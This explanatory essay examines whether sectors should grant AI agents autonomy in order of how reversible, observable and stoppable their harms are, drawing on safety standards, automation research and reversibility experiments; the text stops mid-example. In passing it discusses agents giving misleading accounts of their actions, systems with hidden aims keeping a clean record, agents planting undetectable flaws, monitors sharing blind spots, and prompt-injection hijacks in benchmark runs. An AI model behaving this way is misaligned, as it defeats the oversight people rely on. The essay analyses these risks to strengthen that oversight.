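# Deciding which sectors let AI act on its own first, by how reversible the harm is

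## What it means to hand control to an AI

AI systems write and run software, operate web browsers and update business records, often without a person approving each step. Companies, regulators and governments are deciding, mostly case by case, where these systems may act alone. One answer is to start with sectors where the harm from a mistake comes slowly, shows early and is easy to stop and undo, and to end with sectors where it is sudden, hidden or permanent. This rule has no standard statement, so anyone who wants to apply it has to assemble it from guidance that mostly deals with single actions rather than whole sectors.

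People disagree about whether reversibility should decide which sectors hand control to AI first, as a public dispute in November 2026 showed. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, expect people to hand authority to superintelligent systems and think that in many cases they should. Mills also quoted a February interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei has in mind AI that far surpasses people, so this is more a long-term aim than a schedule. Still, a rule based on reversibility would leave most of these fields until last. People who favor handing over control cite self-driving cars, and say that refusing the machine makes no sense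 once statistics show it is safer. They rank fields by how much better AI does than people, and give less weight to what happens when it fails.

Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will. According to Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he said the reporting had blurred the difference between an AI that governs society and an AI that completes one task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Axios stood by its reporting. The difference is real, but it does not settle which sectors should come first, because the harm from some tasks is easier to prevent or reverse than the harm from others. A driving error can kill within a second or two. A badly designed drug has to get through trials before it reaches many patients, and a programmer can often restore yesterday's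 version of the code.

### Agents

The systems in question are AI agents, a term with no agreed definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's wording, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, which depends on whether a language model directs its own process and tool use. For questions of control, the broad definition in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) is enough. It defines an agent as a software system that contains one or more AI models, operates in some environment and takes actions there. Such actions include fetching a web page and clicking a button that places an order.

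*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) included a product only if it could do most of a task without continual input, pursue a broad goal through at least three uses of outside tools on its own, change things on a computer as well as converse, and cope with vague instructions and new tasks. Thirty widely used products qualified. The paper also points out that agents raise a new problem because they can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot often does harm only when a person acts on what it produced. An agent therefore removes a person who might have noticed a mistake before it caused harm.

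A handover gives an AI system the authority to make and carry out a class of decisions without a person approving each one. It can be partial. An accountable person can set an operating envelope in advance, meaning the kinds of actions the system may take alone and the limits it must stay within.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe a person's role when an AI system acts. A person is *in the loop* if they must approve each action before it happens. A person is *on the loop* if the system acts by itself while they watch and can stop it. A person is *out of the loop* if the system acts and they learn of it afterwards or not at all.

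The vocabulary is older than today's AI. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, finds it in a 1965 review for NASA, which distinguished only between systems with a human in the loop and systems without one. The three-way version owes much to the debate over weapons. In 2012, Human Rights Watch divided robots into those that use force only on a human command, those that a human operator oversees and can override, and those that need no human input. The boundaries varied even within that debate. According to *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic (IHRC), the US Defense Department's term "autonomous weapon system" also includes weapons under human supervision. The two organisations applied their own term, "fully autonomous weapons", to some weapons that technically have a human on the loop.

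DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks the Defense Department should drop terms such as "in the loop" and "on the loop", partly because the choice of term depends on how one draws the loop. Adaptive cruise control, for example, adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. If the process is driving the car, the driver is in the loop, because they steer and switch the system on and off. If the process is keeping a distance from the car in front, the same driver is only on the loop. The complaint is fair, but for most purposes the terms are clear enough if one first names the class of decisions and then says where the person stands in relation to it.

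Feng and colleagues offer a finer scale, based on the user's role. They keep the model, its tools and the request the same throughout, and vary only how the agent involves the user. The request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| Role of the user | Who plans and acts | What the user can still do | The same request at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
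| Operator | The user; the agent helps on demand | Direct everything | The agent suggests search terms and summarises reports that the user is reading |
| Collaborator | Both | Edit the agent's work or take it over at any point | The user analyses the data and leaves the reading to the agent |
| Consultant | Mostly the agent | Give feedback, ask for changes, pause the work | The user objects to one step and the agent redraws its plan |
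| Approver | The agent, except when it is stuck or about to do something consequential | Approve, refuse, supply passwords, say beforehand what needs approval | The agent chooses the datasets and a report format, and asks the user to confirm the format |
| Observer | The agent | Read the activity logs or use an emergency off switch | The agent delivers a finished report |

These roles do not correspond exactly to being in, on or out of the loop. An approver is in the loop for actions that need approval, and on it or out of it for everything else the agent does. An observer is on the loop when watching the log with the off switch at hand, but out of it when reading the log the next morning. Feng and colleagues also allow the "user" to be another AI, so an agent whose approver is a second agent has no person in its loop.

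Their main argument is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very able agent ask before every step, or let a weak one run alone on simple work. Someone chooses the level of autonomy, and could choose differently for a hospital than for a warehouse. At present the level varies with the type of product. Staufer and colleagues placed chat assistants mostly between operator and consultant, and browser agents at approver or observer. Agents that businesses build to run in the background often range from consultant to observer once they are live. Staufer and colleagues could find no documented way for the user to stop the agent in four of the 30 products, and all four can run autonomously.

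### Handing over decisions and handing over trust

A person who approves whatever the system recommends has in effect handed over the decision, even if they are still formally responsible for it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who face one prompt after another stop paying attention to what they approve, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. In a test described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers caught a planted dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, predicts that where a machine can repair a flaw in seconds, organisations will come to see the approval step as a bottleneck and remove it. The person would then go from approving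 each action to monitoring the system, and later to reading summaries of what it has done.

Forecasters who write scenarios of advanced AI distinguish between handing over *decisions* and handing over *trust*. People hand over decisions when they let an AI system decide by itself, or with human approval that is only a formality. They hand over trust when they put the system in a position to do them serious damage and depend on it not to.

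A programmer hands a little control to an AI by giving a coding agent a general goal and accepting each suggestion unless it looks absurd at a glance. A committee with legal authority over a superintelligent system could hand over much more. Suppose the system has just negotiated a treaty with its foreign counterpart, and the committee approves the treaty because each time it objected in the past, the system patiently explained why the committee was wrong and the members ended up agreeing.

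People can hand control to an AI by trusting it, at small or large scale. A firm might get most of its code from an agent skilled enough to plant a security hole that nobody there would find. At the large end, an AI developer might let thousands of copies of one system help run the company's network security and design the next system. If the current system is less trustworthy than it appears, the developer loses control of it, and perhaps everyone else does too.

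Either can happen without the other. A board may be certain that a candidate for chief executive would tell the truth and obey orders, and still not want that person making the decisions, because the candidate's appetite for risk differs from the board's. Conversely, the firm in the small example may make every design choice itself and still be unable to detect sabotage. It isn't always clear what counts as handing over trust. A company's employees could ruin it if they all acted together, yet few shareholders would say they had handed over trust.

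The distinction between handing over decisions and handing over trust matters for any rule that relies on learning from mistakes. Ordinary bad decisions tend to show up in the record eventually, but a system with hidden aims could have a clean record until it acted on them. Good results in low-stakes work are therefore much better evidence for handing over decisions than for handing over trust.

### Four criteria, and why order could matter

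The rule sorts sectors by four criteria. *Time to harm* is the time from a wrong action to the damage it causes. *Observability* is how soon and how reliably a person or an independent check can detect that something is going wrong. *Override speed* is how long it takes to decide to stop the system and then stop it. *Reversibility* is whether people can restore the earlier state at a known cost and within a known time.

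The order in which sectors hand control to AI matters only if early handovers make later ones safer. They can, because people learn from mistakes, but only if they survive them and can still correct what they do next. *Metis AI* (2026) summarises a 1974 result by the economists Arrow and Fisher that formalises this point. When a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, keeping the ability to choose differently later has a value of its own, which they called quasi-option value. A calculation that treats the decision as a one-time choice omits this value.

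An invented example shows how much the value of waiting depends on whether damage can be repaired. Suppose officials think an AI system is 80% likely to be sound. Handing over control brings a benefit of 10 if it is sound and damage of 30 if it is not. The expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, so handing over is better than never doing so. Now suppose that waiting a year would reveal whether the system is sound. The officials would then hand over only to a sound system, for an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8, less any benefit lost during the year. If the damage is permanent, waiting is therefore worth up to 6. But if they could stop the system and repair everything for a loss of 1, handing over at once would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 1 = 7.8, and there would be almost no reason to wait. Much of the information about an AI system comes from using it, and officials can get that information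 with little loss in sectors where harm is reversible.

A good record in one sector may not justify autonomy in the next. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI, lets a system gain autonomy on a type of task only through evidence from lower tiers of autonomy, and a system that has never done that type of task starts as "unproven" regardless of its general capabilities. By that standard, a perfect record in scheduling deliveries is no evidence that a system can dose patients. Knowledge of how to monitor an agent and how quickly staff react to an alarm might still carry over. Starting with sectors where harm is reversible also delays the use of autonomous AI in safety-critical fields. If an AI would save lives in one of those fields, each year of delay means deaths it would have prevented, which is the strongest argument for starting there.

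One practical difficulty in deciding by sector is that published frameworks mostly grade tasks or actions. *HAIF* grades types of task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), from Google DeepMind, lists criticality, duration, verifiability and reversibility among the characteristics of a task. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* sets the degree of human involvement by an action's consequence, reversibility, urgency, verifiability and exposure to attackers. Human approval also appears to depend on the action in practice. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) found human approval in 36% of the work loops in a public collection for coding agents, concentrated where an action was destructive, involved money, or reached live or outside systems.

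One industry can therefore have several grades at once. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) describes a prototype for dispatching work in mines in which an agent can suggest an action, act after approval, or act automatically, depending on the situation. It acts automatically only when the action is reversible and someone has authorised it beforehand. Anything irreversible or safety-critical goes to a human dispatcher. To rank mining against other sectors, someone would have to grade it as a whole from judgements like these, deciding which of its actions count and how much weight to give the worst of them. They may end up doubting that a sector is the right unit.

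The evidence for such an order comes largely from older automation, because AI agents are too recent to have a long record of thoroughly investigated accidents. Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues indexed, 24 came out or gained major agent features in 2024 and 2025. Trading programs, radiation machines and missile batteries have a longer record. Many of those systems contained no AI, but their accidents show how fast harm spread, whether the people in charge could see it, and what recovery took.

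Older cases of automated control show little about how an AI model behaves. Engineers could at least try to list in advance what an older control program might do. Mitchell and colleagues stress that nobody can list every possible sequence of an agent's actions and failures, because developers build agents to be flexible, and that agents can also give misleading accounts of what they did. The older cases are therefore more useful as warnings than as reassurance. Where a simple program did harm faster than its operators could respond, an agent acting at the same speed will give them no more time, and its actions will be harder to interpret. Decades of safe operation by a simple program are much weaker evidence that an agent in its place would also be safe.

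## Whether a person can step in before harm is done

A person on the loop can prevent harm only if they notice a mistake, decide to act and bring the system to a safe state before the damage happens. Time to harm, observability and override speed therefore belong in one calculation:

intervention window = time to harm − (detection time + decision time + stopping time)

Observability determines how long it takes a person to detect a problem, and override speed is the time needed to decide to intervene plus the time needed to stop the system. If detecting, deciding and stopping together take longer than the time available before harm occurs, the person may have an off switch but cannot use it in time. The system counts as stopped only when it reaches a safe state. Cutting the power to a self-driving car's computer at motorway speed is instant, but the car is still moving and nobody is steering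 it.

### An example in seconds

Suppose an AI system runs the pumps at a fuel depot and by mistake starts filling a tank that is nearly full. The tank will overflow in 120 seconds. The fuel reaches the alarm level after 60 seconds, the operator takes 40 seconds to understand the alarm and decide to stop the flow, and the valve takes 30 seconds to close. The valve is therefore closed after 130 seconds, ten seconds after the tank starts to overflow. The table shows what happens if the depot improves one thing at a time.

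| Change | Time to harm | Detect | Decide | Stop | Intervention window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 60 | 40 | 30 | −10 |
| The alarm sounds in half the time | 120 | 30 | 40 | 30 | +20 |
| The operator decides in half the time | 120 | 60 | 20 | 30 | +10 |
| The valve closes in half the time | 120 | 60 | 40 | 15 | +5 |
| The fuel flows at half the rate | 240 | 120 | 40 | 30 | +50 |

Saving a second helps equally at any stage of the response, so the depot gains more by halving the longest stage, here detection, than by halving either of the other two. Halving the flow rate helps even more. The alarm then takes twice as long to sound, but the time between the alarm and the overflow also doubles, from 60 seconds to 120. However, this slows every delivery, including those where nothing goes wrong.

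Average response times can mislead. With the earlier alarm, the operator has 60 seconds to decide. An operator who takes 40 seconds nine times out of ten and 90 seconds the tenth time averages 45 seconds but still lets the tank overflow in one incident out of ten. Engineers plan for the slow case. According to EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from an association of industrial equipment users, a safety system should respond quickly enough "under worst case conditions".

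### Process plants and cars

Engineers in the process industries have for decades compared the time available to prevent harm with the time a person needs to act. IEC 61511, their standard for automatic safety systems, defines *process safety time* as the time between a failure in the process or its basic control system that could lead to a hazardous event and the event itself, if the safety function does not act. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) explains that an operator who answers an alarm has to detect the problem, understand it, decide what to do and do it, all within that time. It cites an industry guideline of 20 to 30 minutes as the shortest acceptable response time for an alarm that is to count as a layer of protection. *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*, a guide from the consultancy The Petro Solutions, gives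 10 to 15 minutes as typical when the operator can act from the control room, and considerably longer when someone has to walk out to the equipment.

Akintoye and Harrow tested three alarms in a computer model of a distillation column for a chemical plant. In one scenario, they shut off the refrigerant that cools gas on its way to a compressor. The gas started at 62°C, the alarm was set at 80°C and the compressor's limit was 120°C. The other two scenarios were a build-up of pressure and a loss of liquid from the bottom of the column. In all three, the time available to respond was well below the guideline, so the engineers could not count the alarms as protection, however alert the operator was.

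The time available to step in depends on when the count starts. The standard measures it from the failure, but Akintoye and Harrow's formula measures it from the alarm, dividing the distance between the alarm setting and the dangerous value by the rate of change. Ed Marszal, a member of the committee that writes IEC 61511, explained the difference in a January 2025 podcast from his consultancy, Kenexis. Suppose the cooling pump on a reactor fails. The coolant keeps moving for a while, the reactor warms through its normal range, and the heat then has to reach the sensor. Minutes may pass before any safety device could detect the problem, and Marszal would subtract them all from the total. The committee was working on a separate term, *maximum equipment response time*, for the time that remains.

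Stopping also takes time. Marszal's firm usually allows ten seconds for an automatic safety function: one for the sensor, one for the computer and eight for the valve. The valve gets the most time because it closes at roughly an inch of its diameter per second. A 30-inch valve needs about half a minute, which better software would not shorten.

Carmakers use a similar quantity, the *fault-tolerant time interval*. According to the 2024 engineering paper *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, the car-safety standard ISO 26262 defines it as the shortest time from a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event. The car's own safety mechanisms have to detect the fault and react within that time. Engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs, but they currently judge subjectively when the hazard begins. If time to harm is partly a judgement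 in a car, whose physics engineers know well, estimates for a hospital or a stock exchange will be rougher.

ISO 26262 also grades *controllability*, which is how well the people involved can avoid harm by reacting in time. The classes are C0 (controllable in general), C1 (simply controllable), C2 (normally controllable) and C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable). The class, the severity of the harm and how often the situation arises together determine how strict the safety requirements are, from A to D. For a potentially fatal failure in a common driving situation, the requirement is B for C1, C for C2 and D for C3. The standard thus treats a driver's ability to step in as part of the car's protection, and sets stricter requirements for the car when the driver is less able to do so.

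That credit is hard to justify in an automated car. The Volpe National Transportation Systems Center, a US government research centre, applied the standard to systems that keep a car in the middle of its lane. The analysts assumed C3 for cars that need no driver, some of which may have no steering wheel or pedals. They had more trouble with cars that steer and control their speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road. In principle the driver can take over at once, but research on drivers casts doubt on this. The analysts therefore assessed each hazard twice, once for an attentive driver and once for an inattentive one, whose inattention they treated as "foreseeable misuse".

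The calculation so far covers one accident in one machine, but failures can also spread. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow described systems with *tight coupling*, in which a failure in one part quickly reaches others and leaves little time to correct it. The steps in such a system must follow a fixed order without delay, and any spare capacity has to be designed in beforehand. Perrow classed dams and nuclear plants as tightly coupled and universities as loosely coupled. A lecturer who falls ill, for example, can give the lecture next week. Tight coupling shortens the time to harm, and stopping the part that failed may not stop the damage, because it has already spread to other parts.

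Perrow saw a further difficulty in tightly coupled systems that are also complex enough for their parts to interact in ways nobody foresaw. Operators need to carry out drilled responses at once because of the tight coupling, but they also need to be able to stop and think on the spot when an unforeseen interaction occurs. An organisation can't easily train the same people to do both.

### Why an override can fail when someone needs it

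If an alarm fails to sound, a problem can go undetected indefinitely, because operators see the same thing they would if all were well. At the Buncefield oil depot in England in 2005, a level sensor failed, so operators got no high-level alarm as a tank filled. An independent switch that should then have shut off the flow also failed, and the fuel overflowed and exploded. Akintoye and Harrow blame both equipment failure and human error. Failed alarms also left operators unaware of trouble during the North American blackout of 2003.

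Supervisors also lose time when they have too many systems to watch. Suppose one person checks 20 systems in turn and spends five seconds on each. A round takes 100 seconds, so on average 50 seconds pass before the person notices a fault and can start deciding what to do. Alarms shorten this delay when faults occur one at a time, but if two occur together and each needs 40 seconds of thought, the second has to wait 40 seconds. According to Petro Solutions' guide, an alarm may not count as protection at all if the operator is also doing other critical work, such as unloading a tanker. Twenty agents built on one AI model are particularly hard to supervise because the same unusual input can mislead all of them at once.

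People also tend to stop checking automation that is usually right, a habit known as complacency. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the evidence in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). One of the main experiments in their review, which Parasuraman and two colleagues published in 1993, used a simplified flight simulation. Volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with faults. The volunteers were supposed to catch any faults it missed. They caught about a third when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it kept switching between high and low. Volunteers who only had to watch the gauges did well in either case, so much of the problem seems to come from how people divide their attention.

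*Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites the 2010 review's finding that complacency affects experts as well as novices and resists training and instruction, so telling people to be careful does little. The paper recommends planting known faults in the stream of work and recording how many the reviewer catches. It also hypothesizes that, when the volume of work is high, auditing a sample of actions inside preset limits will catch more errors than asking a person to approve every action, and it describes how to test this. A simpler recommendation is to hold drills and measure how long it actually takes to halt the system.

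Even a person who responds to the alarm needs time to take control. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured that time in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017). They put 26 drivers in a simulator of a car driving itself along a motorway at 70 miles per hour, and from time to time the car signalled them to take over. In some runs the drivers were reading when the signal came. Takeovers took from about 2 to about 26 seconds, and reading added about a second and a half to the typical time. At 70 miles per hour, a car covers roughly 60 metres in 2 seconds and 800 metres in 26.

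There was no emergency in the experiment and the drivers could take their time, so these figures probably overstate how long people need when a crash is imminent. But a driver who rushes can grab the wheel before working out what the other cars are doing. The spread in times is the more useful result. If a carmaker allowed ten seconds, most drivers would take over in time, but a few would not yet be in control when the automation switched off.

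### Why AI is harder to observe

A level sensor in a fuel tank works without information about why the level is rising. People can rarely monitor an AI agent with a measurement like that. An agent might look up a customer, change an address and issue a refund. It may have permission for each step, and the sequence may be wrong only because of what the customer asked for. A monitor has to understand the task to detect the mistake. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses *monitorability* to mean how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

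Monitors commonly rely on both an agent's actions and the reasoning it writes down as it plans. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that, in the institute's pre-release tests of models, several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Detecting a problem may therefore take longer from one model to the next, even if the task and the staff stay the same, which would leave people less time to step in.

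Developers often use a second AI as the monitor. It is fast enough, but how well it detects the agent's mistakes depends on how independent the two systems are. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes a way to measure this independence. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 10% of jobs, and when testers plant mistakes from other sources, the monitor misses 10% of them. If the two systems fail independently, serious mistakes go undetected in 1% of jobs. But if the monitor shares the agent's blind spots and misses half of the agent's own mistakes, they go undetected in 5%. The paper calls the ratio of the actual rate to the rate expected under independence the *coincident-failure ratio*, which is five in this example.

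Nobody has yet measured this ratio across AI systems that write, defend and attack the same software, but related experiments suggest that it will often be above one. One study the paper cites tested code from twelve models and found that programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than chance would predict. Another study it cites found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. A monitor that reacts within a millisecond leaves plenty of time to intervene, but only on the mistakes it recognises.

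### What to do when the window is negative

If a person can't step in before the harm, asking for human approval or supervision achieves nothing. The depot could first try to give a person enough time to step in, for instance by slowing the flow. A bank could hold large transfers for an hour. If nobody can slow the process enough, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* leaves two choices, letting the machine act alone inside an operating envelope or not automating the task. If an action falls outside the envelope and cannot wait for approval, the machine may not take it.

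Whether it is safer to leave the decision to a person depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose intruders are copying patient records from a hospital's server and will have them all in two minutes, while a competent analyst needs ten minutes to judge whether the traffic is an attack. If the decision is left to the analyst, the intruders will have all the records before it is made. If software disconnects the server by mistake, staff lose access until someone reconnects it. The short time to harm is therefore a reason to automate in this case. The three alarms in Akintoye and Harrow's model support the same conclusion, that the plant needs an automatic shutdown where an operator would be too slow.

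Suppose the software can also delete the server's data to keep it from the intruders. A wrong deletion does its damage as quickly as a wrong disconnection, and the hospital may never get the data back. The analyst is still too slow to intervene, but here that is a reason not to let the software act on its own. So the hospital has to consider whether a person could step in in time both for the harm that the software could prevent and for the harm that it could cause.

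*Builder, Defender, Breaker* would allow fast, unsupervised action mainly where someone can undo it, such as when software blocks a suspicious address and the block expires automatically. The paper acknowledges that physical systems, where actions often cannot be undone, would need separate treatment.

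## What makes harm reversible, and why it should count

A hospital whose software wrongly deletes patient records can recover them only if someone kept a copy. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring exactly what an AI agent changed. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The party responsible for the agent must already be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. And outsiders must not have seen, received or acted on the change. An audit log that lists every value an agent overwrote meets only the first condition. It doesn't give anyone permission to restore the old values, and it doesn't help if a customer has already read an email the agent sent.

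### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi grade actions by what recovery would take, and suggest how much freedom an agent should have with each class.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing has changed | Reading a database | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the earlier state, with all three conditions met | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then tell someone |
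| R2, compensable | A known further step that leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Creating a database table that leaves a small trace when someone deletes it | Ask, or stay within a budget approved beforehand |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Closing a browser tab that holds unsaved text | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No known way to recall the effect or make up for it | Sending a message to outsiders | Never act alone |

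A person is therefore in the loop for R3 actions. For R1 actions, the agent tells the person afterwards, who can then have the earlier state restored. An action with several effects takes the class of its worst effect, and an action the software does not recognise counts as R4. The classes describe what happens when a tool works as intended, so they leave out malfunctions. They also leave out severity, so a fully compensable action can still do serious harm before anyone compensates for it.

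*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action, whoever authorises it. It contrasts a pending case note, which a caseworker can amend before submission, with a completed filing, which takes a formal cancellation or an appeal to reverse. An agency that limits its AI agent to writing drafts makes the agent's mistakes easier to undo without changing the model or the staff. Reversibility is therefore partly a design choice, and a sector that scores badly today could score better after investing in backups, drafts and delays.

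### What happened when researchers tried to undo things

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools, which are functions that an agent can call to work with things such as files, databases and payment services. They classed 333 as changing nothing. Of the other 203, they classed 115 as irreversible and only 31 as fully restorable. Toolmakers can already mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but they have no mark for actions that can be compensated for. When Waghmare and Sufi translated the toolmakers' marks into the five classes, the marks differed from their own labels for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare.

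The labels are drafts that AI helped to write, and they did poorly in a check. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI had proposed, and settled on a rating for 148. Only 75 of these ratings matched the draft label, while 67 were stricter and six were more lenient. Sufi agreed with the label "restorable" for only one of the 31 tools that had it. Waghmare and Sufi do not treat the match rate as a measure of accuracy, because Sufi was a co-author and saw the AI's suggestions, some of which were wrong. Some of the disagreement was about whether outsiders might notice a change and who could reverse it. If people cannot settle those questions for a single software function, they will find it harder to settle them for a whole sector.

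Waghmare and Sufi replayed recordings of 2,158 agent runs from two public benchmarks to see how often a guard based on the classes would interrupt an agent. All the runs used one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Of these runs, 949 contained planted instructions meant to hijack the agent. The attack succeeded in 47, and the researchers could link 29 of those successes to a particular action. A simple rule that requires approval whenever an agent changes something would have paused 18 of the 29 actions. The guard based on the classes would have paused all 29, because it also requires approval for any action that could send data out once the agent has read data.

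All 11 additional catches depend on treating a request for a web page as a possible leak. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the guard asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simple rule, so it did not reduce interruptions. A replay cannot show how the person would have answered or what the agent would have done next.

The recovery experiments tell us more about what "undo" means. In one, an agent edited a file, a second writer then changed it, and the researchers tried to reverse the agent's edit. Restoring the saved copy erased the second writer's work in all eight trials. A more careful method compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file. It removed only the agent's edit when the second writer had changed a different paragraph. When both had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve the conflict.

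A database test gave a similar result. An agent created a table, and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its earlier state, so the recovery looked perfect, but the new row was lost. In Git, which programmers use to store successive versions of their code, a contributor saved a new version after the agent had saved one. The usual undo command then removed the latest version, which was the contributor's, and left the agent's in place.

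These small tests used artificial files and writers who took turns, so they do not show how often recovery fails in real use. But they show that an undo has to preserve later work as well as remove the mistake. That gets harder the longer a mistake goes unnoticed, because people keep building on it. Poor observability can therefore make a reversible error impossible to undo cleanly.

The same action can be reversible in one setting and irreversible in another. When the researchers closed a browser tab and reopened it, unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a more elaborate editor did not come back in any of the three.

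### Restored records and lasting consequences

Undoing an action does not always undo its consequences. Suppose an AI system wrongly stops a family's housing benefit. A month later the agency fully reverses the decision and pays the arrears, but by then the family has missed its rent and lost the flat, and it remains homeless. Similarly, an exchange that cancels a mistaken trade can't undo what other traders did because of it.

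Paying the arrears is partly restoration, because the family gets the money it was due. Any further payment for the lost flat is compensation, which makes up for harm without restoring the earlier state. The distinction is less clear when the loss is money, because one banknote is as good as another. If a bank refunds a wrong charge the same day, most customers are back where they were, but a refund a month later may come too late for someone who needed the money for rent.

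*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) ranks eleven types of harm from most to least irreversible. Environmental harm comes first, and financial and occupational harm comes last because restitution, new jobs, insurance or welfare can usually repair it. Several of those remedies compensate for the harm without undoing it, so a stricter definition of reversibility would make financial harm look less reversible. The categories are also very broad. Bodily harm, ranked third, includes both minor injuries that heal and deaths. A ranking of sectors will have the same problem, because an average over such different harms describes none of them well.

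Some losses have no adequate substitute. Sunstein's *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) argues that when people call the loss of a species irreversible, they often mean that the species was unique and that people do not value it the way they value money, as well as that the loss is large and permanent. A payment may be fair without undoing the loss. So when an AI system makes decisions about children, homes or reputations, the fact that people can be compensated for its mistakes is weak evidence that those mistakes are reversible.

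Someone also has to judge whether a substitute is good enough. In Waghmare and Sufi's R2 class, the party on whose authority the agent acts must find the remaining difference acceptable. That test is sensible for a company's own database, but poor when a customer bears the loss, because the party that caused the harm then decides whether the customer has received enough.

Ethical theories also differ on how much reversibility matters. Khan and Prithula compare eleven of them and find that reversibility is central for utilitarians, who judge acts by their results, but secondary for deontologists, who judge acts by duties, and minor in theories based on rights. Under theories based on duties or rights, a border agency whose AI system has an innocent traveller held for an hour has wronged that traveller even if the error does no lasting damage. A rule that lets AI act alone wherever mistakes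 are reversible gives little weight to such wrongs.

### How much is lost, and who bears it

A simple formula combines reversibility with the speed of the response:

unrecovered loss = damage per minute × minutes until stopped × share that cannot be recovered

The minutes are counted from when the damage starts. If the intervention window is negative, they measure how late the response is. At the fuel depot, the valve closed ten seconds after the tank began to overflow, so fuel escaped for ten seconds.

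Slower harm gives people more time to stop it, but that reduces the loss only if somebody uses the time. Suppose an AI system overpays a company's suppliers by $2,000 a minute. Staff stop it after 30 minutes and recover 90% of the money, so the unrecovered loss is 2,000 × 30 × 0.1 = $6,000. Another system leaves a pump leaking solvent into the groundwater, which does $20 of damage a minute. Nobody notices for five hours and nobody can remove the solvent, so the unrecovered loss is 20 × 300 × 1 = $6,000. The two losses are equal, even though the leak does damage at a hundredth of the rate.

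The formula treats the three quantities as independent, but often they aren't. Suppose the share the company can't recover grows by one percentage point a minute, as suppliers spend the money. Before adding the cost of the recovery work, stopping the payments after 10 minutes leaves a loss of 2,000 × 10 × 0.1 = $2,000. Stopping them after 20 minutes leaves 2,000 × 20 × 0.2 = $8,000, so taking twice as long quadruples the loss. For damage that happens all at once, such as an explosion, a single figure for the total damage has to replace the first two terms.

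The total also doesn't show who bears the loss. The company or its insurer bears the $6,000 from the overpayments. People who drink the water bear most of the $6,000 from the leak, and they had no say in whether the system should run the pump. If the operator compensates them, it takes on their loss, but the groundwater stays contaminated.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, show how sectors can end up adopting AI in the wrong order. In their economic model, each firm adopts a new technology when that is profitable, but bears only part of the damage if the technology turns out to be harmful. Firms therefore adopt too early. If firms bear the least of the damage in the sectors that would harm society most, the sectors that should adopt last adopt first. Their example is social media platforms, which could profit from AI-generated disinformation that is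 disastrous for democracy.

In the model, a tax on using the technology, set for each sector, could correct this. The tax would be higher where firms bear less of the damage and where a sector is less likely to be able to switch back. But regulators may not know enough to set such taxes. Acemoglu and Lensman show that delaying adoption in the sectors with the greatest potential damage can also do better than leaving the order to firms.

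### The value of being able to change course

Reversibility also matters before anything has gone wrong, because it preserves quasi-option value, the value of being able to choose differently later. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) makes this argument about nature. Sunstein retells its example of officials who must decide whether to keep a redwood forest or open it to clear-cut logging, without knowing how much people will value the forest later. If they keep the forest, they can still allow logging next year, but they can't reverse the decision once it is logged. *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) reaches a similar result. The argument can justify waiting even when it means giving up some benefit, provided that more information is coming.

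Suppose we add a first year to the earlier example of an AI system that is 80% likely to be sound. Adoption is worth 1 in that year, and after that it is worth 10 if the system is sound and −30 if it is harmful. We also assume that everyone learns which it is after a year, whether or not anyone adopts the system.

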